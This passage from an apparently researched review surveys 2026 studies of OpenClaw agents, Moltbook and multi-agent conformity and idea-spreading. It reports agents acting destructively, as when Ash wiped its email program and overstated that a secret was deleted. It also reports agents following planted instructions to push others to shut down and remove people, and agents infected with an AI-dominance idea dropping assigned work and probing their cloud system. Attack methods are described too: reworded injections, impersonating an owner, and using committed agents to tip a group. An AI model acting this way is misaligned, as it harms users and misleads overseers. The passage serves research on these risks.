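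### *Agents of Chaos*: OpenClaw agents in a laboratory

Nobody had a full record of what happened on Moltbook. Shapira and colleagues, by contrast, ran OpenClaw agents on machines they controlled and kept the logs. They set up six agents, four on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and most had email accounts. The agents talked with their owners, other people and in some cases each other on Discord, a chat service. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, often trying to make them fail.

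Shapira and colleagues deliberately used a permissive setup. The agents could run any command, which is not OpenClaw's default, and they talked to many people, against OpenClaw's security advice. The researchers were looking for single clear examples, so their cases show that a failure can happen, but not how often.

In one case a researcher asked the agent Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a password secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its own email program after the researcher had approved this twice. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the mail provider's server. Ash later wrote about the episode on Moltbook, and its account led another agent to add the episode to a list of "arrests" for stealing a password. The accusation was false, because the researcher had invented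 the password and asked for the deletion.

In another case, some agents appeared to be answering each other without end, and their alarmed owner shut one of them down. It turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep them writing. The researchers then created a loop deliberately by telling Ash and another agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages. The two agents did so for about an hour before stopping on their own. People had opened the conversation with a question about how agents coordinate, but the agents themselves turned it into a project and designed a coordination protocol. Without the logs, the accidental loop would have looked like the better example of agents running out of control.

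The most serious case of influence between agents involved a human attacker. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a constitution for the chat server and keep a link to it in memory, then added harmful instructions to the document. Ash refused to follow them about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording them until it complied. Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down and removed people from the server. It also shared the link and explained the document when other agents asked about the constitution. Unlike the infectious prompts that Lee and Tiwari tested, the constitution contained no instruction to pass it on, so an agent can apparently spread an attacker's text just by being helpful.

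Contact with other agents could also make an agent more careful. A researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same owner, but Doug refused and Mira complied. Later the two posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Doug warned Mira that the researcher was trying the same trick on both of them, and Mira announced that it would refuse such requests in future. Each agent had first handled the request alone, so this comes close to comparing agents apart and together. But it involves only one pair, and the researchers found no lasting note of the new rule in Mira's memory files, so Mira might not have kept to it.

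The same two agents resisted a researcher who posed as their owner and claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both recognised the message as a trick, and on Discord they agreed that they had handled it well. Shapira and colleagues consider this success fragile. The agents had checked the claim by asking the account that the impostor had supposedly taken over, and neither questioned the other's reasoning. Their agreement made them more confident but gave them no new evidence.

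Other refusals were firmer. One agent refused every attempt to make it post malicious instructions for other agents on Moltbook, even when the researcher disguised them. Ash would not forge the sender of an email, whatever reason the researcher gave. Shapira and colleagues still caution against reading much into a failed attack. Several of them had failed to impersonate an owner before one attempt worked, and that agent then deleted its own memory and instructions.

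### Who is responsible

Shapira and colleagues use the wiped email program to ask who is at fault. They name the researcher who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers of the harness and the company that trained the model. They do not choose among these candidates, and they use the word "responsibility" only for people and institutions. The developers' share of the blame looks smaller here than it would elsewhere, because the research team itself had lifted OpenClaw's limits.

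Shapira and colleagues argue that responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent's action sets off another's. They think current agents lack what accountability would require. An agent cannot reliably verify who is speaking to it, and it has no stable picture of whom it serves and who else its actions may affect. In practice, it tends to satisfy whoever is most insistent or wrote last. Better engineering could fix some of the failures, but they regard prompt injection as a structural feature of language models. At a minimum, they want those who build and run agents to state what human oversight exists and what it can be expected to catch.

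Even so, they could name the person behind nearly every incident, because they had access to the machines, the logs and the twenty testers. They still could not settle who should be held responsible. On Moltbook, investigators often did not even know what had happened.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook by late 2026

OpenClaw continued after the initial excitement faded. In February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. In March the Chinese government restricted its use in state agencies and banks. Microsoft's chief executive had likened OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing a product based on it. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August, with quicker installation and sessions that several people can share. The sandbox, which keeps untrusted code away from the rest of the computer, is still off by default,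 and OpenClaw stores passwords without encrypting them.

In February Moltbook began requiring accounts to solve a puzzle before posting. The puzzle was designed to be easy for a language model and slow for a person, but 10a Labs notes that people could still get past it. Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed sum, and the site was still running in late 2026.

Meta has since announced a much larger plan. Yildirim (2026), in *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hopes to have billions of the company's Muse agents working together in a network. How they would work together is still unclear. Because every agent would come from one company, it should be easier than on Moltbook to establish which agent did what. The agents would also have more in common, so a flaw in a shared model or prompt could affect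 very many of them at once.

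## Early 2026: how much of Moltbook's behaviour came from people

Within two weeks of Moltbook opening, researchers had evidence that people were behind some of the site's strangest posts, but they could not say how many. They had to infer an owner's involvement from signs such as when an agent posted, who it replied to and how closely it resembled its owner.

### The rhythm of an agent's posts

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, relied mainly on the timing of posts. The first version covered 91,792 posts, and the latest covers 226,938 from the site's first fourteen days. An agent that acts only at its heartbeat should post at regular intervals. If its owner also tells it to post at other times, the intervals become uneven. Li measured this unevenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap.

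Suppose one agent's gaps are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours. The average is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation about 0.07, so the coefficient is about 0.02. Another agent's gaps are 0.2, 9, 1 and 6 hours. The average is almost the same, 4.05 hours, but the standard deviation is about 3.6, which gives a coefficient of about 0.9.

Li treated a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. The second agent looks uneven, but its coefficient falls between these thresholds.

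| Coefficient of variation | Li's class | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

By this measure, 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. The other 82% of accounts posted too rarely for Li to classify them.

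The shares depend heavily on the method. In the first version, Li counted 26.5% of accounts as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced, using fewer days and accepting accounts with only three posts. With so few posts, even the formula for the standard deviation matters. For four gaps, many statisticians would divide by three instead of four, which would raise the second agent's coefficient from 0.9 to 1.03 and move it into the irregular class.

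### Whether other evidence agreed

Li needed independent evidence that uneven timing meant human involvement, and the first version seemed to provide it. In that version, 18.3% of the very regular agents and 28.5% of the very irregular ones had owners with no Twitter followers, a possible sign of throwaway accounts. Irregular agents also posted more promotional material. In the larger collection, however, neither the owners' profiles nor the content of the posts was significantly related to timing.

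After Moltbook shut down over the exposed database, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, compared with 36.9% of all accounts, and concludes that people came back first. Both percentages come from the first version of the paper, but in the latest version 54.8% of all accounts are irregular.

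Li also reports that the share of regular accounts rose from 9.2% just before the shutdown to 47.9% in the four days after the restart. Li's explanation is that heartbeat agents resumed before people did because they needed no manual reconnection. This contradicts the claim that people came back first.

The shutdown may also have distorted the measure. An agent that posts exactly every four hours for a fortnight, apart from one 44-hour outage, has 73 gaps of four hours and one of 44, which gives a coefficient of about 1.02. Li's method would classify it as irregular even though nobody had prompted it. Li describes discarding gaps shorter than a second but does not mention discarding the outage. If the outage stayed in, most accounts that were active before it and soon after it would look irregular, which could produce much of the 87.7% regardless of who was running them. The length of the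 outage is also unclear, because Li calls it 44 hours long but gives start and end times almost 68 hours apart.

The outage cannot explain all the uneven posting. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, applied Li's threshold to posts they had collected by 2 February, before the restart. They flagged 2,142 accounts as human-influenced, about half of the accounts in their sample that had enough posts to measure. It remains uncertain why so many accounts posted irregularly.

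### Irregular agents and regular scripts

An agent can post irregularly without any human prompting. If an agent wakes every half hour and posts at random with probability *p* at each of these heartbeats, the expected coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*). This is about 0.95 for an agent that posts one time in ten, and it falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three quarters of its heartbeats. Moltbook's instructions suggested posting when there was something to share, so an agent that followed them would often skip a heartbeat. If it posted more on days when the site was busy, its coefficient could easily exceed 1.

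Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, lists further causes of uneven timing. An agent may respond when another mentions it, reach the site's posting limits, or stop because its owner has closed the laptop or run out of paid access to the model. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) scheduled its own Moltbook agents to run every 20 minutes, but sometimes had to restart sessions by hand and change how often they ran. Missing data can also make timing look uneven. Lewis's collection has 290,251 posts from a slightly shorter period than Li's, so Li's must lack some posts, and each missing post merges two intervals between posts into one longer interval.

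Lewis concludes that strict regularity can prove automation, while irregularity is only weak evidence of a person. This seems right, but automation doesn't prove that an agent chose what to say. For example, a person can write a script that posts advertisements every hour, and Li's method would class the account as autonomous.

Li's data contain a large example of automated activity with a human purpose. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about 32% of all those collected up to 5 February, and nearly all of them appeared on 5 February itself. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes all four accounts to a single operator. However, their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which could also point to several operators or to deliberately varied prompts.

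### How owners shape what agents write

An owner can also influence an agent without changing when it posts. If the agent's personality file says that it distrusts governments and loves cryptocurrency, it may post about both at regular intervals. *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that the owner in practice determines what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it discusses. That is probably too strong as a general rule, since the paper also acknowledges that some owners leave their agents a lot of freedom.

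Luo and colleagues compared the posts of 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on Twitter, using 43 features such as topics, moral vocabulary, mood and sentence length. Agents resembled their own owners more than chance would explain on 37 of these features. For example, an owner who often wrote about cryptocurrency tended to have an agent that did so too. The resemblance was weak, however, with a highest correlation of about 0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

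When Luo and colleagues removed the accounts with irregular timing, 32 of the 37 relationships remained significant. The resemblance also appeared among agents whose owners had not written a public description for them. Luo and colleagues think that much of it may come from everyday use, as an agent picks up its owner's interests from conversations and files. If so, an agent could post about its owner's favourite cryptocurrency without the owner asking for the post or knowing about it. Both the owner and the agent would have contributed to such a post.

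The daily pattern of posting is equally ambiguous. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and took this as indirect evidence that people ran most agents interactively. Luo and colleagues found that posts were spread across the whole day and concluded that most posting was automatic. They measured the evenness of posting at 0.984, where 1 means the same number of posts in every hour. But a site with twice as many posts in the busier half of the day would also score about 0.98, so the two findings are compatible. A daytime peak could also come from automatic agents running on laptops that are off at night.

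Better evidence for automation comes from March. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that daily posts halved after the heartbeat was redesigned on 1 March. If owners had been requesting most posts individually, the redesign should have had much less effect.

### Many replies, few conversations

Zhang and colleagues also examined whether agents were really interacting. Their data covered 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from 27,269 agents over nine days, from 28 January to 5 February. Within days, agents were discussing government, trade, mutual aid and religion, which made the site look like a young society.

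The average sentiment score of Moltbook's content fell from 0.62 to about 0.10 within 48 hours. Zhang and colleagues compare this with early internet forums, where a rush of newcomers changed the tone. The comparison suggests that newcomers could explain the fall without any influence between agents. Moltbook had only 149 agents in this data on 30 January. If 150 early agents had kept a score of 0.62 while 10,000 newcomers arrived with an average of 0.09, the overall score would have dropped to about 0.10 without any agent becoming more negative. Researchers would have to follow the same agents over time to find out whether they had made each other more negative.

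The replies looked even less like those of a human community. Half of all first comments arrived within 16 seconds, but conversations rarely continued. Direct replies to the original post made up 88.8% of comments, and only 0.09% of comments were at least two levels further down. Of the 148,273 pairs in which one agent had replied to the other, only 4.1% had replies in both directions. Agents that talked most about consciousness and identity had 38% fewer conversation partners than those that talked about them somewhat less.

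Zhang and colleagues call this an illusion of sociality, because the agents wrote about community but did little of what holds one together. They also found signs of coordination, such as shared naming patterns or duplicate text, in 13.7% of agents. In one case, the same cryptocurrency command appeared 2,411 times under 136 agent names.

However, low reciprocity does not rule out influence. Agents mostly read a feed of new posts and commented on whatever was there, so they had few chances to interact with the same agent again. An agent can also pick up an idea from a post without replying to its author.

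### Toxic posts and the accounts behind them

In *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) were the first to measure on a large scale what agents discussed and how much of it was harmful. They collected 44,411 posts from before 1 February and used GPT-5.2 to assign each one a topic and a toxicity level. Two researchers had labelled 381 posts by hand, and the model matched their labels about 92% of the time.

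Nearly a third of the posts were greetings and other social chat, while 11% dealt with identity, memory or consciousness. Jiang and colleagues rated 73% of posts as safe and another 8% as merely edgy. The rest, just under 19%, were toxic, manipulative or malicious, close to the share 10a Labs later found in a larger collection.

The risk varied greatly by topic. About 93% of posts on technology were safe, compared with 40% of those on politics. Posts about economics, which included token sales and trading tips, had the highest share of malicious content, at 6.3%. This is consistent with people trying to make money, although an agent could also repeat a scam it had read without being told to.

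In one hour on 31 January, two thirds of all posts on Moltbook were harmful. Jiang and colleagues also found that a single agent had published 4,535 nearly identical posts less than ten seconds apart. Because these rates are based on posts rather than agents, a few accounts can make a whole population look hostile. They are therefore good evidence of what an agent on Moltbook was likely to read, but much poorer evidence of how agents in general behaved.

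### Whether agents changed one another

Two studies of the site reached nearly opposite conclusions about how much agents influenced one another. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found several signs of influence. When a post attacked another agent, 13.7% of the comments below it were also hostile, compared with 3.6% below other posts. For 71% of the 9,214 agents they could compare, posts written after the agent's most popular post tended to resemble its stated personality less than earlier ones did.

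Neither result shows that influence was the cause. An inflammatory subject could have provoked each commenter even if none had seen the others' replies. Agents also drifted from their stated personalities during their first week, so those with a popular post might have changed anyway. Feng and colleagues did not compare them with similar agents that had received few votes.

Their clearest evidence that agents reacted to other accounts comes from 9 February, when cryptocurrency spam made up 96% of the day's posts. Agents complained about this kind of spam in communities devoted to other subjects, including some that it had not reached. Of 886 posts discussing the cryptocurrency scheme, 305 were complaints. These reactions are far from a lasting change in behaviour.

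In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for lasting changes and found hardly any. The site's average subject matter settled quickly, but individual agents remained different from one another. Neither votes nor the agents they had interacted with had much effect on their later posts, a pattern the paper calls "interaction without influence". Both studies may be right, since an agent can answer a hostile post with hostility and then carry on as before.

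Lewis found a more convincing case of influence by tracing a single idea. *Isnad* is the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars check to judge whether a saying attributed to Muhammad is authentic. On 29 January an agent called AI-Noon, which assisted a Muslim household, described this practice as an early method of error correction. Within hours another agent, eudaemon_0, was using AI-Noon's religious vocabulary, and it later applied the idea to checking who had written and inspected a piece of software. Over the next ten days, other agents used the word *isnad* in 4,618 posts and comments. Of these, 1,431 named eudaemon_0 and only 34 named AI-Noon.

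Thousands of agents are unlikely to have come up with such an unusual comparison independently. Some of the count must be replies that only repeated a word from the post above, so it overstates how many agents adopted the idea. A person also contributed, since AI-Noon's owner had set it up with religious teachings and prayer reminders. The agent found a new use for this material, and others passed it on.

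### What became of the viral stories

Li tried to trace six of the site's famous themes to their origins. For each, Li searched for the earliest post with certain keywords, checked the timing of the account that wrote it, and compared how common the theme was before the shutdown and after the restart.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in the theme's share of posts | Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
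| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism, the lobster religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

None of the six began with a clearly regular account, but this is weak evidence because only 15.3% of the accounts Li could classify were regular. Timing is known for four of the first accounts, and four accounts drawn at random from those Li classified would include no regular ones about 51% of the time.

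Li treats the decline in these themes after the restart as further evidence that people had kept them going. But mentions of "my human" also fell sharply, which Li attributes to an interruption in Moltbook's own suggestions to agents. A theme may also fade because it is no longer in the news or because new accounts post about other things.

The consciousness theme shows how uncertain the tracing is. Li traces it to a post of 28 January about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and considers such sophisticated writing more likely to be human, but language models easily produce text of this kind. The author was probably an agent called Dominus, which wrote a post on the same subject that day or the next. Lewis found that Dominus once posted a 601-character comment less than half a second after its previous one, so software must have submitted those comments. Dominus's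 owner could still have suggested the subject of the post.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work Li summarises, found that several widely shared screenshots behind the more dramatic claims came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. Zhang and colleagues found hostility to humans in only 0.47% of posts, while 9.92% were favourable to humans.

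Its apparent popularity was misleading too, because the top posts' scores cannot represent the opinions of independent agents. The highest-scoring post in Zhang and colleagues' data, titled "NUCLEAR WAR", had more than 730,000 upvotes on a site where they counted about 27,000 agents. Three of the next most popular posts urged agents to free themselves from human control, and Li attributes the accounts that posted them to the single spam operator.

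It is still unknown who wrote most of the original posts. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) concludes that no method can establish whether an individual Moltbook post was autonomous or directed by a person. An investigator trying to determine the origin of Crustafarianism, for example, would need the founding agent's personality file, its logs and its owner's messages from the days before 29 January. Researchers working from Moltbook's public posts had none of these.

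## Spring and summer 2026: conformity, group size and spread between agents

Researchers could not rerun Moltbook's agents, so they could not determine how much those agents had influenced one another. From March to August 2026, several teams turned to simulations, where they could control what each agent saw and repeat every run. They examined how conformity can sway a whole group, whether the number of agents changes the outcome, and how far an idea can spread from agent to agent.

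### Two forces on each agent

In May 2026, De Marzo and colleagues published experiments in which agents, usually in groups of 50, chose between two opinions. The experiments used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political, such as globalism and nationalism, and a few trivial, such as pizza and pasta. At each step, a program picked one agent at random and showed it a list of all the other agents and their current opinions. The agent then chose which opinion to support. It had no memory, and the prompt did not tell it which opinion it had held before.

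Unlike the naming game and the security alerts of Magistrali and Shani, this set-up neither rewarded agents for matching nor told them to. They still tended to follow the majority. They also had biases of their own, so that even when the others were evenly split, they might choose one opinion more often. De Marzo and colleagues found that one formula described both forces. The probability that an agent chooses opinion A is

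P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here *m* is the number of agents holding A minus the number holding B, divided by the total, so it runs from −1 (everyone holds B) to +1 (everyone holds A). The majority force, β, measures how strongly agents follow the others. The bias, *h*, is positive if agents lean towards A and negative if they lean towards B. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between −1 and +1.

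The group is in balance when agents choose A just as often as the group already holds it. This gives the paper's central equation:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

If β is 1 or less, the equation has only one solution, on the side the agents lean towards, and a group that starts elsewhere drifts to it. If β is greater than 1 and the bias is small enough, the equation has a second stable solution on the other side, and a group can get stuck there.

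### A worked example

Suppose *m* = −1 when every agent holds the aligned opinion and *m* = +1 when every agent holds the misaligned one. Here "aligned" means only the opinion that the agents lean towards. Let β = 1.5 and *h* = −0.1, a slight bias towards the aligned opinion.

An agent that sees an even split (*m* = 0) chooses the misaligned opinion with probability ½ [1 + tanh(−0.15)], or about 43%. A developer who tested it this way would find a mild preference for the aligned opinion.

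Now suppose 88% of the group already hold the misaligned opinion, so that *m* is about 0.75. The right-hand side of the equation is tanh(1.5 × 0.65), which is also about 0.75. Each agent asked will choose the misaligned opinion 88% of the time, so the overall share stays about the same even though individual agents keep changing their answers.

| Share holding the misaligned opinion | *m* | What happens to a group near this point |
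|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.91 | It stays |
| 66% | 0.32 | It moves away, in either direction |
| 88% | 0.75 | It stays |

The group's final state therefore depends on where it starts. If more than about 66% of the agents start on the misaligned side, the misaligned share rises to 88%, and if fewer do, it falls to 5%. A group of 50 could eventually move from one stable state to the other by chance, but De Marzo and colleagues found that such states can last a very long time.

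A stronger bias removes the trap. The misaligned state exists only if the size of *h* is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 1.5 the limit is about 0.14, which means that agents facing an even split choose the aligned side no more than about 60% of the time. For β = 2 the corresponding figure is 74%, and for β = 3 it is 93%. If agents follow the majority strongly enough, they can keep each other in a position that almost all of them would reject when the others were evenly divided.

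De Marzo and colleagues used this limit to count how many of the 100 opinion pairs could trap a group. The share was over 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

### Tipping points

Committed agents, like those that Ashery and colleagues added to the naming game, can also push a group into the misaligned state. De Marzo and colleagues use *z* for the ratio of committed to ordinary agents. The tipping point is the value of *z* at which the group's old state becomes unstable and the ordinary agents switch to the other state.

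In the worked example, a group that starts in the aligned state tips into the misaligned one when *z* reaches about 0.19. With 50 ordinary agents, nine committed ones would be too few and ten would be enough. If the ten then left, the group would remain stable at 88% misaligned. Only two agents committed to the aligned opinion would be needed to bring it back, since the ordinary agents already lean toward that opinion. These numbers are calculated for a very large group, and in a real group of 50, chance would make the thresholds less exact.

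De Marzo and colleagues found both lasting and temporary shifts when they added committed agents to 50 ordinary ones. With 35 committed agents, a group choosing between gender self-identification and biological sex classification changed sides and did not change back after the 35 left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 committed agents moved the other 50 only while they were present. The researchers report that in some cases fewer than 10% committed agents were enough for a lasting shift, which would be fewer than five beside 50, but this applies only to the most vulnerable pairs.

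Agents respond to the opinions they see, so a few very active accounts, like the four that wrote a large share of Moltbook's early comments, could have the effect of a much larger group. De Marzo and colleagues add that an attacker without a group might still sway a single agent by showing it a made-up list of other agents' opinions.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) later found that committed agents had a different effect. Making 10% of a group stubborn moved its average opinion by at most 0.15, but often stopped the agents from agreeing. Groups using a Llama model reached consensus in every run without stubborn agents and in none with them. For Qwen-7B, the consensus rate fell from 91.4% to 70.4%. This is consistent with De Marzo and colleagues' results, since 10% would also be too few to tip the group for many of their opinion pairs. The form of the answer may matter too, because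 agents can settle somewhere in between when opinions lie on a scale, but not when they must choose A or B.

Because chance affects each run, estimating a tipping point reliably takes many more runs than the three per condition that Ashery and colleagues used. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) tests each share of committed agents in 200 runs and defines the tipping point as the smallest share at which the group changes sides in at least half of them.

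### Whether such bare choices say much

The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments had almost no information except the others' choices. They could not exchange reasons, most of the models did little or no reasoning before answering, and choosing nationalism over globalism had no consequences. An agent in that position may copy the majority because it takes the list of choices as a hint about the expected answer.

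De Marzo and colleagues tested part of this objection by introducing the list in five different ways, for example as a survey or as a group discussion. The S-shaped curve appeared every time, and it also held for groups of 20 to 500 agents, so conformity is a robust result for this task. But the list of vulnerable opinions depends on the wording, which changed β and *h* enough to move some opinion pairs into or out of the range where a group can get stuck. All five versions still ended by telling the agent to reply only with its opinion, so they do not show how an agent with a job, a memory and time to reason would behave.

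Many of the models were small, with between 8 and 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers set during training), but the evidence suggests that conformity won't disappear as models improve. Within three model families, De Marzo and colleagues found that the larger version usually followed the majority more strongly, although the difference was marked in only one family.

An earlier study by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, described in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, found limits on how large a group could be and still reach agreement. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurement on six models and found no limit for the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. It attributes the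 older limits to failures of perception. Weaker models lose track of which opinion is ahead in a long list, so better models can conform in larger groups partly because they count better.

Models also conform on questions that have a right answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) counted a model as conforming only if it had answered correctly alone and then switched to the majority's wrong answer. A majority described as holding a safety credential had a strong influence whether or not the model had one, while a majority without the credential had more influence on a model that also lacked it. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, groups running on four of the eight models reliably came to agree on false claims through discussion.

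Together, these studies show that agents can influence one another to keep a position that each is inclined to reject. They do not show that an agent would take a harmful action for the same reason. However, Anderson reports that some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 reasoned that they should continue because their peers were continuing.

### The same agents in larger and smaller groups

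Flint, Aiello and colleagues, writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026, returned to the naming game to find out what happens when only the number of agents changes. In their paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, the rules were the same, but each group had to settle on one word from a pair. The eleven pairs carried social meaning, such as "her" and "his". All agents in a group ran on the same model, which was GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or Qwen's QwQ-32B.

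Running a language model for each of a million agents would have been far too expensive, so Flint and colleagues simulated the groups from a table of each model's choices. With two words and five remembered encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers gave each model every one of these memories and recorded the probability that it would choose each word. They confirmed that the simulations closely matched games played by the models themselves.

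Contact between agents sometimes amplified a bias that individual agents already had. It sometimes created a new one. For example, agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" regularly settled on "African". Contact could also reverse a bias, as when individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

For "White" and "African", the effect of size on GPT-4o groups was as follows:

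| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

Luck matters most in small groups. If two of three agents happen to match on "White", that word soon fills all three memories and the group settles on it. In a group of 1,000, chance matches on both words happen all the time and largely cancel out. A slight bias in how agents respond to their memories, however, affects every encounter and eventually decides the outcome.

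Flint and colleagues also described an infinitely large group, in which luck plays no part. If *x*ₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, it changes over time according to

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The first term on the right represents the agents that lose memory *k* when a new encounter changes their memory. The sums represent the agents that gain it, where Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory *i* ends up with memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. For most models and word pairs, the equation predicts that agents starting with empty memories will agree on one particular word. In some cases agreement on the other word is also stable, but a large group that starts with empty memories does not reach it.

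The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for Llama on "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen on "Black" and "White". But large Llama groups often failed to agree on "old" and "young" or on "less" and "more".

### Why one group size is not enough

A developer who tested GPT-4o agents in groups of three would probably miss their preference for "African". About 12 of 20 runs would settle on it, and a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. A group of 1,000 of the same agents would almost always choose "African". A test of five Llama agents would not show the reversal on "straight" and "gay", which starts at six agents. Results for one model also do not carry over to another. Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although individual agents had almost the same preferences.

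The slight lean towards M in Ashery and colleagues' earlier experiments with groups of Claude agents may have been chance, or a weak sign of a preference that would become obvious in a larger group. Flint and colleagues did not test Claude.

Group size had nearly the opposite effect in the earlier study by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, where groups beyond a certain size stopped agreeing. Each agent in that study read a list of everyone's choices, which grew longer with the group, while an agent in the naming game reads five encounters regardless of group size. A developer testing for size effects therefore has to reproduce both the number of agents and what each one will see in real use.

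Flint and colleagues predicted the behaviour of whole groups by questioning a model about one memory at a time. Quadir's conclusion, in the announcement of the study for City St George's, University of London, that no amount of testing single agents would reveal such outcomes is therefore too strong. Such a test can cover every memory when there are 1,365 of them, but not when an OpenClaw agent's notes can contain any text. Developers of such agents have little choice but to run them in groups of several sizes.

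The experiment is as stylised as the one by De Marzo and colleagues. To avoid triggering safety refusals, Flint and colleagues prompted the model to predict what "Player 1" would choose, so the biases may partly reflect the model's predictions about someone else. Agents gained points for matching, and any agent could meet any other. The researchers also ran a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Biases still grew stronger with group size, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur in this version.

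Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between what individual agents prefer and what the group chooses, and they make no claim about which word is better. Their study shows only that changing the number of agents can change a group's decision when everything else stays the same. They argue that collusion and deception should be tested at different group sizes before anyone assumes that size doesn't affect them.

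### Ideas that agents pass on

In these experiments, agents influenced each other only through their choices. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion in *Mind Viruses*. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents who adopt it to pass it on. Lee and Tiwari's infectious prompts were an early example, but Papadopoulos and colleagues concentrated on ideas that spread through open argument, in settings closer to real work.

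In the first setting, six agents shared a coding project and could message each other. One of them was prompted to spread an idea and could only send messages. The ideas were concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the dominance of one country, and the dominance of AI over people. Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts over several generations and kept the versions that spread best. After 30 turns, they counted an agent as infected only if its own memory file clearly argued for the idea.

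The two harmless ideas spread among nearly all the models tested. The idea of AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Few ideas spread when the carrier could reach only one teammate, which then had to persuade the rest.

Infected agents also behaved differently. In one run with the whale idea, Haiku agents wrote software for translating whale calls and planned to contact marine biologists, but could not do so because they had no email. Some Gemini agents that adopted the idea of AI dominance stopped their assigned work, wrote files to preserve the idea and discussed shutting out teammates that had not joined. The most serious action Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded, an attempt to reach the surrounding cloud system, occurred in one of 20 runs.

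The second setting tested whether an idea could spread through a long chain of brief meetings. Two agents exchanged messages, then forgot everything about the conversation except what they had written to their files. If the second agent's files contained the idea and a reason to spread it, that agent then met a new one. The agents could edit their own file of standing instructions, which was modelled on OpenClaw's personality file.

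An idea grows in such a network if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. If the chance of infection at a meeting is *p*, each infected agent has to meet more than 1/*p* others. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested messages that asked agents to take actions ranging from creating a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting a user's files. Agents that had copied the message into their standing instructions infected the next agent in 55% of meetings, so two meetings each would be enough for growth. Agents that had stored it in another file did so in only 17%, mostly because they never mentioned it.

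Broader ideas often lost their original meaning as they passed between agents. One message promoting American dominance became, several agents later, a remark about the Linux system the agents ran on. Another, a call for AI rights, became a general promise to take other minds seriously. Both kept spreading after they had lost their original point. An investigator who read only the last messages might not recognise the idea that started the chain.

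### How easy it was to stop them

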